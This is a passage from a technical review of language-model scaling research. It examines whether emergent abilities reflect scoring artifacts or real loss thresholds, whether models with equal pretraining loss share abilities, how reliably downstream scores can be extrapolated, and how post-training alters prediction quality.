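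Berti and colleagues object that edit distance counts only one error when a model answers 2724 instead of 9724, although the answer is wrong by 7,000. They also object that the charts with extra test questions use a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks like steady progress. Both objections are fair, but they don't change the main result, which is that the smaller models were getting better at arithmetic before exact scoring showed it. The rise in the share of right answers was also real, and someone who needs right answers would have noticed it.

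Wei and colleagues had themselves considered whether the scoring rule explained the jumps. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answers was already improving in models whose scores were still near chance. But on the three tasks where the models had to write their own answers, the loss curve bent at about the size where the scores jumped, and that bend is harder to attribute to scoring. They also tried scores that give partial credit, such as BLEU, and the jumps remained. This doesn't rule out scoring as the cause, because a score can give partial credit and still distort gradual progress. Schaeffer and colleagues say that one of the ROUGE scores, which also gives partial credit, does this.

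### Multiple-choice tests

When the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single token, its length can't explain a jump in the score. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2024 that the score on such tests depends on the probability a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one.

Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.10 and the highest-ranked wrong option 0.15. A larger model gives them 0.20 and 0.25. Its loss on the right option is lower, at 1.61 nats instead of 2.30, but it still gets the question wrong. A third model gives them 0.25 and 0.20 and gets the question right, though its loss is only 0.22 nats lower than the second model's. Predicting the score requires knowing how both probabilities change, and the loss on the right option measures only one of them.

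The losses on the right and wrong options often change together. On three multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues found that both fell as models grew, then separated at about the size where the scores rose. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, note that Xia and colleagues had seen the same pattern during training, with the losses separating only near the end. A model may first learn which words sound like an answer, which makes every option more probable, and only later learn which option is right. Much of the smooth fall in loss on the right option would then come from progress that doesn't help the model answer the question.

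A score that uses all the options can also mislead. Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing rule with the Brier score. For each question, it adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower is better. Under this score, the jumps they had found in Google's LaMDA models disappeared.

Du and colleagues objected that a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. On a test with four options per question, each correct equally often, a model that always assigns a probability of 1 to the first option has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that assigns 0.25 to every option scores 0.75, though it is no better at identifying the right answer. Only a score below 0.75 shows that a model can tell right answers from wrong ones. By their calculation, only the largest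 LaMDA model beat the equivalent baseline on the four tasks that Schaeffer's team had plotted, though they had to infer how the team had scaled its scores. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes from this exchange that whether a score is continuous matters less than how it compares with the baseline for the task.

### A threshold in the loss

Du and colleagues at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University studied the loss at which abilities appear, rather than the model size. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text with the same tokenizer. The two smaller models read 3 trillion tokens and the largest read 2.5 trillion. The team saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 datasets.

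| Kind of task | English test | Chinese test | When scores began to rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | TriviaQA | NLPCC-KBQA | From the start |
| Choosing what happens next | HellaSwag | ClozeT | From the start |
| Reading comprehension | RACE | C3 | From the start |
| Deciding what a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande | CLUEWSC | From the start |
| Exam questions | MMLU | C-Eval | Below a loss of about 2.2 |
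| Mathematics word problems | GSM8K | GSM8K-Chinese | Below a loss of about 2.2 |

On the first eight tests, scores rose almost in a straight line as the loss fell, with correlations between −0.96 and −0.99. On the other four, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token. On MMLU, which has four options per question, they stayed at about 25%. As the loss fell further, scores climbed gradually, so Du and colleagues' plots of score against loss show a bend rather than a vertical jump.

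The team also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens each. Models with the same loss again had about the same scores, whatever their size. None of the 28 did clearly better than chance on the four hard tests, including those with 6 billion parameters, the same size as the model that passed the threshold after training on far more text. Du and colleagues therefore proposed defining an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss.

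To test whether the scoring method caused the bend, the paper rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability given to the right option and the Brier score. Both measures beat their chance baselines only once the loss fell below about 2.2. The Brier score improved before that, but only towards 0.75, which a model can reach without reading the questions. This is good evidence that scoring doesn't fully explain the bend on these two exams. The paper doesn't report the same check for the mathematics problems, where scoring may explain more of the flat stretch because a model has to get through several steps to reach one exact answer.

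The format of the questions doesn't explain the bend either, because RACE also consists of multiple-choice questions with worked examples in the prompt, and its scores rose from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that the four tests whose scores rose late are harder. Berti and colleagues add that the results are correlational and so don't explain why these abilities appear at this loss rather than another.

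### Why 2.2 does not carry over to other models

The 2.2 threshold is specific to this family of models, so a forecaster can't use it for other models as the known point on the loss curve that Branwen said was missing. Loss per token depends on the tokenizer, and with tokens 10% longer the same threshold would be 2.42.

The mixture of text also affects the average loss, since a larger share of code would lower it. Du and colleagues accept that losses on different training texts aren't comparable, and suggest testing all models on one public text with a correction for vocabulary size.

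That would put the losses on a common scale, but the threshold could still differ because models learn different things from different training texts. A model trained on a lot of mathematics might start solving word problems while its loss on ordinary web pages was still fairly high. The model size at which an ability appears varies for similar reasons. A 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and a LaMDA model with 137 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have benefited from more multilingual text and code, and from a tokenizer that splits numbers into single digits.

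### Identical training runs with different results

Most studies of emergence train one model of each size. But training involves chance, because the parameters start at random values determined by a number called the seed. For each model size, Zhao and colleagues (2026), whose work Berti and colleagues describe, trained 200 to 250 small transformers that differed only in their seeds. They trained the models on two artificial tasks, counting and addition with the digits in reverse order, and tested them on longer inputs than those used in training.

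Near the size where an ability seemed to appear, the copies fell into two groups, those with the ability and those without it. The chance of having the ability rose smoothly with model size. A smooth rise in this chance can look like a jump. In an invented example, copies with the ability score 90% and those without it score 10%.

| Model size | Chance of success | Average score | Most common score |
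|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 18% | 10% |
| 2 | 40% | 42% | 10% |
| 3 | 60% | 58% | 90% |
| 4 | 90% | 82% | 90% |

A developer who trained one model of each size would most likely see a jump between the second and third sizes. With other seeds, the jump might come earlier or later. The average score over many seeds would rise steadily, but no single model would have that score.

The two groups also appeared in an experiment with language. Zhao and colleagues took two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and reset their last attention layer and output layer to random values. They then trained each model further with 80 different random seeds on a mixture of news text and MMLU-style questions. When the questions made up 10% or 20% of the mixture, the losses on MMLU answers formed more than one cluster. Loss is a continuous score, so an all-or-nothing scoring rule can't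 have produced these groups. In some cases, a group of weak models was visible in the losses but not in the accuracy scores.

This result seems to conflict with the single curve that Du and colleagues found. The two may still be compatible, because only their three long runs passed the threshold, and three runs are unlikely to show much of the variation between seeds. However, resetting parts of a trained model is an unusual way to start a run, and runs from scratch might vary less. The question will probably remain open for the largest models, because training even one is extremely expensive.

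### Tests of sudden change since 2024

Researchers are still testing these explanations, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text and found a threshold in how models learn facts. Below a certain share of biographies, a model learned almost none of them, even after each fact had appeared thousands of times. The threshold was equally sharp when they measured learning by validation loss.

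Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity, and training uses that capacity where it reduces the loss most. If the loss on web text falls with model size M as A/M^a, the benefit of devoting one more parameter to web text shrinks as 1/M^(a+1). Once that benefit drops below the benefit of storing a biography, the model starts to learn biographies. With a = 0.35, from the refitted Chinchilla formula, a model ten times larger could learn facts that are roughly 22 times rarer. Like the quantization model, this theory predicts that models learn frequent things first, but it also explains why a small model might never learn a rare fact, however long it trains.

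Some thresholds follow from a model's structure. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve with fewer than a certain number of layers, the processing steps that text passes through in turn. The paper offers this as proof that emergence is not a mirage. The result proves that thresholds in size can exist, but not that ordinary abilities have them. A model can get around a shortage of layers by writing out its intermediate steps. In one experiment that Wei and colleagues cite, training models to do this improved eight-digit addition in models with as few as 40 million parameters.

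*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of small models, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point. This supports the idea that the models really did reorganize internally, though a change in vocabulary is very different from gaining a useful ability.

Other results favour gradual change. Sun and Wang (2025), again according to Berti and colleagues, found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks, using the scores of 1,186 models on six of them and 4,569 models on the six harder ones. But the models came from many developers who used different data and training methods. If each model family has its own threshold, pooling the families will produce a gradual curve, just as averaging over seeds does.

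A flat total score can also hide changes in its parts. Wu and Lo (2024) sorted MMLU questions by difficulty and found that as models grew, scores on the hard questions at first got worse while scores on the easy ones got better. If the score on one half of a test falls from 25% to 15% while the score on the other half rises from 25% to 35%, the total stays at 25%. Once models passed a certain size, scores on the hard questions began to improve too, and the total rose sharply. If this explanation is right, part of the jump comes from combining easy and hard questions in one score, and forecasters who track them separately may get some warning of it.

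### How much of the jump comes from scoring

On tasks with long, exact answers, a model can get most tokens right and still score near zero, because one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. The score then climbs quickly as the model makes fewer errors, and large gaps between model sizes make the climb look steeper. These effects seem to explain most of the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic scores. Scoring doesn't explain why models could not tell right exam answers from wrong ones until their loss fell to 2.2, or why otherwise identical training runs split into two groups. Those results point to real thresholds in learning, though an ability may still improve gradually after its threshold, as the exam scores did.

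The jump still matters for the work people want done, even when a different metric makes it disappear from a chart. Someone who can easily check answers may find a model useful when it gets 12% of its 20-token answers right. Someone who has to rely on every answer may need 99%, which takes a per-token accuracy of about 0.9995. For a program of 1,000 tokens that all have to be right, an increase in per-token accuracy from 0.99 to 0.9999, which would look slight on a chart, raises the success rate from 0.004% to 90%.

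A smooth score can reveal progress that a strict one misses, but its curve doesn't show when a system becomes useful. Predicting that requires knowing how many parts of an answer must all be right, whether mistakes cluster in the same answers, and how serious a mistake is. Some forecasters have tried to predict jumps by first predicting a smooth score for the task and then converting it to the strict one. They need examples of the task with correct answers, so the loss on general text is not enough.

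## When models with the same loss have the same abilities

The loss on general text may still be enough to infer what one model can do from the scores of another. When models train on the same data and reach the same loss, they get similar scores on downstream tasks, even if they differ in size, architecture or training settings. Lourie and colleagues call this the perplexity-capability correspondence in their 2026 study of small-scale experiments.

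Suppose a model with a billion parameters reaches a loss of 2.5 and solves 30% of a set of word problems. According to the correspondence, a model with three billion parameters trained on the same mixture of text will also solve about 30% when its loss reaches 2.5. This is a rule linking loss to ability, which Branwen said nobody had, but it applies only to models trained on the same mixture and to losses that some model has already reached. If no model has reached 2.3, we can't use it to predict what a model could do at that loss.

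### Changing everything except the text

The main evidence comes from *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025), which uses a method from research on image classifiers. Researchers there had compared many classifiers' accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of images, and found that the two accuracies rose together along a common line. Most changes to the classifiers or their training did not move the line, but more diverse training data did.

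Mayilvahanan and colleagues drew similar charts for language models, with a model's loss on general text on one axis and its loss on the right answers to test questions on the other. The copies of a model saved during training form a curve on this chart. The team changed one aspect of the training, started again from scratch, and checked whether the new copies fell on the old curve. If they did, the same loss on general text still went with the same loss on the test. The team used more than 6,000 saved copies and nine tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag.

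The curves generally followed a formula that Brandfonbrener and colleagues had proposed in 2024 for a single type of model:

test loss = K × (text loss − E₁)^k + E₂

E₁ is the lowest loss a model trained on a given collection of text could reach on the general text, and E₂ is the lowest it could reach on the test. K and k are fitted constants that determine how much a reduction in one loss reduces the other.

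| What the team changed | Options compared | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | FineWeb-Edu, C4, The Pile | Large |
| Duplicates in The Pile | Kept or removed | Slight |
| Tokenizer | About 128,000 or 50,000 tokens | Minor |
| Architecture | Llama, GPT, Mamba | Very slight |
| Model size | Several depths and widths | None visible |
| Context length in training | 1,024, 2,048 or 3,076 tokens | None visible |
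| Optimizer settings | Learning rate, its schedule, weight decay | None visible |

The result for architecture is the most surprising. Llama and GPT are transformers, which can directly access every earlier token in their context. Mamba is a state-space model, which processes text in order and keeps a fixed-size summary of what came before. The team compared Mamba and Llama models with about 420 million parameters after training each on roughly 8 billion tokens. The test losses below are averages over five tests.

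| Training text | Loss on that text, both models | Mamba's test loss | Llama's test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.88 | 4.04 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | 2.75 | 4.70 | 4.68 |
| C4 | 3.17 | 4.75 | 4.78 |

Switching the architecture changed the test loss by at most 0.16, while switching the training text changed it by as much as 0.87. Architecture still seems to have a small but real effect. Mamba did better than Llama after training on FineWeb-Edu, and a slightly smaller pair trained on the same text differed by 0.18 in the same direction.

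The same experiment illustrates why the training data has to be the same. Averaged over five collections of text, the Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu had a loss of 3.63 and the one trained on C4 had a loss of 3.61, but their test losses were 3.88 and 4.75. Most of the difference came from MMLU, where the losses were 2.14 and 5.04. The model trained on C4 did slightly better on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge. FineWeb-Edu is a selection of educational web pages, which probably explains why the model trained on it did better on MMLU's exam questions.

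These small models scored poorly on some of the tests. One Mamba model never beat guessing on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions for schoolchildren, although its loss on the right answers closely followed the formula. Multiple-choice accuracy also depends on how likely the model rates the wrong options, so the charts support the correspondence more directly for loss on the right answers, a smooth measure of ability, than for accuracy.

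Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found some published models that deviated from the expected curve. These models used weight tying, where the same parameters turn tokens into numbers at the start of the network and numbers back into tokens at the end. The team suspected that weight tying caused the deviation but didn't test this. They also cite Saunshi and colleagues (2024), who added layers to a network as it trained and found that this changed the relationship between perplexity and accuracy. The correspondence has therefore been observed for common ways of building and training models, and it might not hold for new ones.

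### Choosing between designs with small models

If equal loss means equal ability, developers can compare designs without predicting any abilities. A design that reaches every loss with less computing power than another also reaches every ability with less computing power, including abilities that nobody has thought to test.

Lourie and colleagues applied this reasoning to the normalization layers of a transformer, which rescale the numbers passing through the network to keep them in a workable range. Developers can put these layers after each processing step (post-norm) or before it (pre-norm). Researchers took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm, partly because its advantage is clearest in deep models, which take a lot of compute to train. Lourie and colleagues wanted to find out whether researchers could have reached the same answer with small models. Training one model with a billion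 parameters takes about as much compute as training 1,024 models with 34 million, so they could train hundreds of versions of each design.

Before comparing the two designs by loss alone, the team checked whether models with the same loss had similar accuracy. They plotted accuracy against loss on tests where even tiny models do better than chance, such as ARC-Easy, a set of easier science questions. Models of both designs followed the same trend. Pre-norm reached lower loss over the sizes they tested, 4 to 134 million parameters, and was also easier to tune.

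The results were less clear for much larger models. When the team fitted a separate loss floor for each design, the curves implied that post-norm would eventually overtake pre-norm, but pre-norm stayed ahead when they assumed a common floor. Because loss corresponded to abilities, the team could compare the designs by loss alone, but extrapolating the loss was still difficult.

### Repeated and paraphrased text

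It is not always clear what counts as training on the same data, because developers who run short of new text reuse what they have. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) compared two ways of reusing text. They trained some models on the same documents up to 64 times. For others, they had a small language model rewrite each document up to 16 times, for instance as a table or a list of frequently asked questions. The models they trained had 14 million to 600 million parameters.

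On a chart of test results against validation loss, all the runs fell on one curve, whether the extra text came from repetition or paraphrasing. This was true both of average accuracy on five tests, including HellaSwag and reading comprehension, and of the loss on the right answers to harder tests, such as mathematics and programming, on which models of this size score close to zero. The combined results showed no sign that text in the form of questions and answers helped with tests more than expected from its effect on loss.

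Qin and colleagues conclude that validation loss predicts ability independently of the training setting. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because all their documents came from a single collection, Dolma 3. Even the paraphrases used to train some of the models were derived from it. The relationship between loss and ability therefore seems to hold when the wording or the number of repetitions changes, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues' results show that it doesn't hold when the collection changes.

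*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) also trained models repeatedly on fixed collections of text, and found that loss and test results mostly agreed. For example, Min varied the batch size, which is the amount of text a model processes before each time its parameters are adjusted. When one batch size clearly gave the best test results, it was close to the one that gave the lowest loss.

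An exception came from DiLoCo, a method in which several copies of a model train separately for a while before the developer combines them. Min compared it with ordinary training for the same number of steps:

| Training method, after 5,722 steps | Validation loss | HellaSwag accuracy | Average accuracy on eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, batches of 512 sequences | 3.091 | 40.7% | 45.7% |
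| Ordinary, batches of 1,024 sequences | 3.122 | 43.2% | 45.6% |
| DiLoCo | 3.128 | 45.8% | 47.0% |

The method with the lowest loss had the worst HellaSwag score, five points below DiLoCo's. DiLoCo also beat the better ordinary run on HellaSwag at three shorter training lengths, by 1.7 to 3.1 points. But Min tried four DiLoCo configurations and reported the best value for each measure separately, so the loss and the accuracy in the last row may come from different models. Min considers the results promising but not conclusive.

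Gaps of this size on one test can also arise by chance. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, followed seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters as they trained. Scores improved over the long run but rose and fell from one saved copy to the next, and models often switched between right and wrong answers to the same question. In the last fifth of the largest model's training, its multiple-choice score averaged 50.7% with a standard deviation of 2.9 points, while its average over all kinds of task had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. Larger models weren't consistently steadier than smaller ones.

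A difference of two or three points on a single test is therefore weak evidence that two models with the same loss have different abilities. The DiLoCo result is stronger evidence because it recurred at every training length, although those comparisons used related runs.

### Compression and average benchmark scores

Developers train on different mixtures of text, so the correspondence between loss and abilities isn't guaranteed to hold across their models. Loss still seems to be a good guide to average scores. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang et al., 2024) compared public models from different developers and found that average benchmark scores rose almost in a straight line as the models got better at compressing text.

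Compression in this sense is another way to express loss. If a model gives a text a probability of p, its total loss on the text is −log₂ p bits, and a method called arithmetic coding can use the model to store the text in about that many bits. Decoding the file requires the same model. At 0.6 bits per character, a million characters of plain English would take about 75,000 bytes instead of a million.

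Even when scores plotted against compression fall close to a straight line, individual models can differ widely. Suppose average scores are spread evenly from 20% to 80%, and a typical model is 5 points away from the line. The correlation between compression and scores would be about 0.96, but two models that compressed text equally well would typically score about 7 points apart. The correlation is high because the scores cover a wide range, so it is much less useful for choosing between two models with similar losses.

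Averaging over benchmarks also hides differences between tasks. Training Mamba on FineWeb-Edu instead of C4 greatly improved its loss on MMLU but made its loss on HellaSwag slightly worse, and an average partly cancels such effects. Public models may also be more alike than Mayilvahanan and colleagues' models, because many developers take training data from the same parts of the web. The straight line is good evidence that models that predict text better generally have broader abilities, but the training data still matters.

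### Equal loss with unequal transfer

Models trained on the same data to the same loss can still differ in what they have learned. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with artificial text generated by a random grammar, a hidden Markov model (a process that moves between hidden states and produces a token from each) and language models from the OPT family. The team knew exactly how each text was generated, so they could calculate its entropy and train models until their loss was almost as low as possible. Most of their models were transformers that filled in a missing token using the words on both sides, rather than predicting the next one.

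They then measured transfer, or how well what a model has learned carries over to another task. In most tests they discarded the model's output layer and trained a simple classifier on its internal representations, the numbers it computes while processing a sentence. For text from the random grammar, the classifier had to identify the grammatical category of part of the sentence.

Liu and colleagues found three ways to change transfer with almost no change in loss:

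- **Longer training.** After the loss had levelled off, the classifiers' accuracy continued to improve.
- **A larger model.** With the loss almost the same, increasing the size of the model improved accuracy by 6.9% on the random grammar, 4.5% on the hidden Markov model and 2.0% on the text from OPT.
- **A different training method.** The team added a training objective designed to damage transfer without raising the loss. The loss on the random grammar was 3.206, compared with 3.204 after normal training, but accuracy fell from 89.9% to 83.1% on one task and from 49.2% to 42.3% on another.

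They also considered an imaginary model that represents each sentence only by the correct probabilities for its hidden tokens. This model has the lowest possible loss, 3.196, but classifiers trained on its representations reached only 71.2% and 39.7% on the same two tasks. The normally trained model's representations must therefore have contained useful information that was harder to recover from its predictions.

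Liu and colleagues' explanation is that training has an implicit bias towards flat solutions. Among solutions with the same loss, it tends to arrive at those where small changes to the parameters raise the loss only a little. They measure flatness by adding up how sharply the loss curves in the direction of each parameter (the trace of the Hessian matrix), so a lower trace means a flatter solution. On a third grammar task, the normally trained model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the model trained with the damaging objective had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%.

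The bias arises from the randomness of training. Each parameter update is based on a small sample of text, so it is noisy. Because text has entropy, this noise remains even when the model reaches the lowest possible loss. Liu and colleagues prove that the noise is then strongest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. Over many steps, it moves the parameters through the set of solutions with the same loss towards flatter ones. This would explain why longer training helps. Larger models can find flatter solutions because more solutions are available to them, including copies of every solution available to a smaller model.

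A small example shows why a flat solution might transfer better. Liu and colleagues imagined a simple transformer that fills in a missing bracket in a row with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. It can do this perfectly either by counting the brackets of each kind or by combining many random features whose errors cancel out. The researchers prove that the flattest solution is the one that counts, and that it also works for measuring the imbalance in rows with unequal numbers.

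This account is more convincing as an explanation of these experiments than as a general law. The proof about noise covers a basic training method with very small steps, starting from a model already at the lowest possible loss. The transformers in the experiments were trained with a more elaborate method called AdamW. The bracket proof covers only one artificial language. Flatness and accuracy were correlated in the other experiments, but that doesn't establish that flatness caused the better transfer.

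The results also depend on the models' losses being very close to the floor. The two models with losses of 3.204 and 3.206 were 0.008 and 0.010 above it. By the refitted formula, Chinchilla was 0.16 nats above its floor, more than 15 times as far, though the texts are too different for an exact comparison. Liu and colleagues say that the differences they found were most pronounced this close to the floor, and that getting this close with real text would take too much computing power.

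The method of testing matters even more when models reach the lowest possible loss. Two such models give the same, correct probabilities on the kind of text they trained on, so a test that uses only these probabilities can't distinguish them, however different they are inside. Liu and colleagues could distinguish their models because they trained something new on the internal representations. A user who only prompts a model doesn't do this, although an unusual prompt might still reveal differences that the training text does not.

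### The shape of the network

Liu and colleagues also cite *Scale Efficiently* (Tay et al., 2022), which found that deep, narrow transformers did better on downstream tasks than shallow, wide ones with the same pretraining loss. Mayilvahanan and colleagues, however, varied depth and width and found no visible effect on transfer at the same loss.

Tay and colleagues tested their models after fine-tuning them, or training them further, on each task, while Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested theirs without fine-tuning. A deeper network may be better at learning a new task even if it was no better at that task before fine-tuning. Large language models can also differ in ways that appear only after fine-tuning.

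Fine-tuning can't explain every case. According to Liu and colleagues, Xie and colleagues found that larger models learned better from examples in the prompt than smaller models with similar perplexity. Learning this way doesn't change the parameters, so the result conflicts directly with the correspondence between loss and ability. Mayilvahanan and colleagues put no examples in their prompts, so they would have missed such a difference. But Du and colleagues included worked examples in some of their prompts and still found that models of different sizes had about the same scores at the same loss.

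### Eighteen predictable tasks out of 46

A larger challenge to the use of loss comes from studies that try to extrapolate task scores. Gadre and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained transformers of different sizes on several collections of web text and tested them on 46 tasks. They related a task result y to the loss L by a formula of the form

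y = a × e^(cL) + b

where a, b and c are fitted constants. With c equal to 1, the result changes in a straight line with perplexity, as Meena's conversation scores did. A forecaster can then fit the line to small models and extend it to a larger one.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined Gadre and colleagues' data one task at a time. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) followed such a line closely. They sorted the other 28 into five patterns. The last column of the table covers whether each pattern is compatible with the correspondence.

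| Pattern | What happens to scores as loss falls | Could models with equal loss still score alike? |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | They follow a straight line after the transformation | Yes |
| Breakthrough | They stay low, then rise steeply along an S-shaped curve | Yes |
| Inverse | They get worse | Yes |
| Nonmonotonic | They change direction, for example rising and then falling | Yes |
| Noisy | They improve, but with a lot of scatter | Only roughly |
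| Trendless | They show no clear relation to loss | Only if the scores barely vary |

Most of these patterns make abilities harder to forecast without breaking the correspondence between loss and ability. If a score rises and then falls as loss improves, a line fitted to small models will give a wrong prediction for large ones, but every model with a loss of 2.5 may still have the same score. The threshold that Du and colleagues found is an example. Their models all followed a single curve, but nobody could have predicted its bend from the flat part. Lourie and Cho worked on both the 2025 reanalysis and the 2026 study that relies on the correspondence. The later study states that models with the same perplexity have the same abilities even when those abilities are hard to predict.

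Noisy, trendless results would count against the correspondence between loss and ability if the scatter reflected real differences in ability, but scatter can also come from measurement error. Suppose accuracy on a 500-question test rises by 10 percentage points for each 1-nat reduction in loss. If all the models have losses within 0.2 nats of one another, their true accuracies differ by at most 2 points. At 60% accuracy, the standard error from using only 500 questions is about 2.2 points, so the trend would be hard to see.

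In their reanalysis, for example, Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre and colleagues' results with those of Magnusson and colleagues, who had trained models on some of the same text and tested them on ten of the same tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Magnusson and colleagues' models showed no trend, but a trend appeared in Gadre and colleagues' models, which covered a wider range of losses.

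Details of the test can change the pattern too. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, followed a smooth curve in Magnusson and colleagues' data but changed direction in Gadre and colleagues'. Gadre and colleagues used software that offered fewer answer choices, but the two projects also used different prompts, numbers of worked examples and model designs, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. For another task, SIQA, the same software had marked the wrong answers as correct, and the reanalysis left it out.

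Min's review of Gadre and colleagues' work and other studies notes that averages over many tasks are easier to predict than scores on individual tasks. This helps explain how, from the same experiments, one group of researchers can report reliable scaling and another can find it in a minority of tasks. Forecasters can use the average to predict general progress, but not a particular ability.

### Changing the validation text

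To compare models trained on different text, researchers have to measure their losses on a common validation set. The choice of this set can determine which training text appears better. Lourie, Hu and Cho show this with models from Gadre and colleagues' study that were trained on C4 or on RedPajama, another large collection. They measured the loss either on C4 or on a collection of code in 100 programming languages.

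| Test | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | The two training texts give the same curve | Training on C4 looks better |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | Training on RedPajama looks better | Training on C4 looks better |

Both columns use the same models and test scores, and only the loss assigned to each model changes. RedPajama contains a lot of code, while C4 consists of web pages with most code removed. A likely explanation is that the RedPajama models predict code well for reasons that have little to do with answering questions.

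Suppose two models both get 60% on HellaSwag and both have a loss of 3.0 on web pages, but the one trained on RedPajama has a loss of 1.5 on code and the one trained on C4 has a loss of 2.5. If we compare their scores relative to their loss on web pages, the two training texts look equally good. If we use their loss on code instead, C4 looks better, because its model gets the same score despite a much higher loss. Both comparisons are valid but measure different things, and a lower loss on one validation set doesn't establish that a training text is better for a particular task.

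The correspondence applies only to models trained on the same data, so these reversals don't contradict it. But they limit its use for developers, who put much of their effort into choosing data. Developers can compare losses in small experiments to find the more efficient of two architectures, but not the better of two training texts. Lourie and colleagues call this perhaps the most important limitation of their method.

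The 2025 reanalysis relies on two earlier projects, which may share biases that the team didn't notice. Lourie and colleagues also describe downstream scaling laws as unreliable under current practice, but not impossible. They compare them to early neural networks, which were notoriously difficult to train until researchers learned how to set them up. For now, they advise checking for a predictable relation in each task and each experimental setting before relying on it.

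### How much disagreement is left

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different claims. The correspondence between loss and ability concerns models trained on the same data to the same loss, while the reanalysis mainly tests whether scores follow a simple curve as loss changes. Liu and colleagues' results come from models that are much closer to the lowest possible loss than large models trained on real text are. Their results also depend on training a classifier on the models' internal representations.

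Models with the same loss can still differ somewhat in ability, even with the same training data and well above the floor. Architecture made a small difference on FineWeb-Edu, DiLoCo may have improved scores without improving loss, and Xie and colleagues found that larger models were better at learning from examples. The first two effects are small compared with that of changing the training text, but no comparable figure is available here for the third. The correspondence between loss and ability therefore seems to be a good approximation, with a margin of a few points on any single test.

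The approximation is also untested on the most capable models, where it would matter most. For their closest comparisons, Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained models with about 400 million parameters. Qin and colleagues' models had at most 600 million, and the largest in Du and colleagues' study had 32 billion. Companies that train the most capable models rarely publish what text they used. Their own researchers can check whether a new model shares its data with an old one, but outsiders usually can't, so they can't tell whether equal losses should mean equal abilities.

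## What fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and repeated sampling change

A model's pretraining data and loss describe only the base model, the network at the end of pretraining. Post-training then changes the model's parameters before most people use it, and many systems also generate several responses to a problem and keep one. A finished system can therefore improve a great deal while its reported pretraining loss stays the same.

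Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the base model on examples of good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering, often use tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

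*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, takes what it calls the elicitation view, which holds that the base model already has most of the knowledge and ability but can only continue text, and that post-training turns what it has into useful answers. If that is right, pretraining largely determines how good the finished system can become, but the pretraining loss doesn't show how much of that potential the developers have brought out.

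### Better answers, worse predictions

Training a model to give good answers can make it worse at predicting text. In the earlier example of "tea" (90%) and "coffee" (10%), a model rewarded for naming the more common word will learn to give "tea" nearly all the probability. At 99.9%, its answers are as good as they can be, but its loss is 1.0 bits, compared with 0.47 for a perfect predictor.

Recent reasoning models are slightly worse at predicting human behaviour than the base models they were trained from. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions by the average negative log-probability they gave to people's actual responses. The base model did better in almost every direct comparison. The average effect size was 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.11 for models fine-tuned to follow instructions, both below the 0.2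 conventionally considered a small effect. In successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, however, the base models got better at predicting people and the gap between them and their instruction-tuned versions widened.

Post-trained models also produce less varied text. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) measured this in a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters by calculating the perplexity of the model's own responses to prompts from a toxicity test. Perplexity fell from 7.10 in the base model to 6.32 after supervised fine-tuning, and to 6.25 or 6.15 after further training on human preferences, depending on the method. The drop means that the model chose among fewer likely continuations. It isn't an improvement, because perplexity on the model's own responses doesn't measure how well the model predicts what other people write.

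Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, pretrained models with only 30 million parameters on C4, a dataset of ordinary web text, and then fine-tuned them on other material, such as mathematics problems or Python code. Fine-tuning raised the models' perplexity on C4. Up to a point, a higher learning rate, which makes larger changes to the parameters at each step, led to lower perplexity on the new material and higher perplexity on C4.

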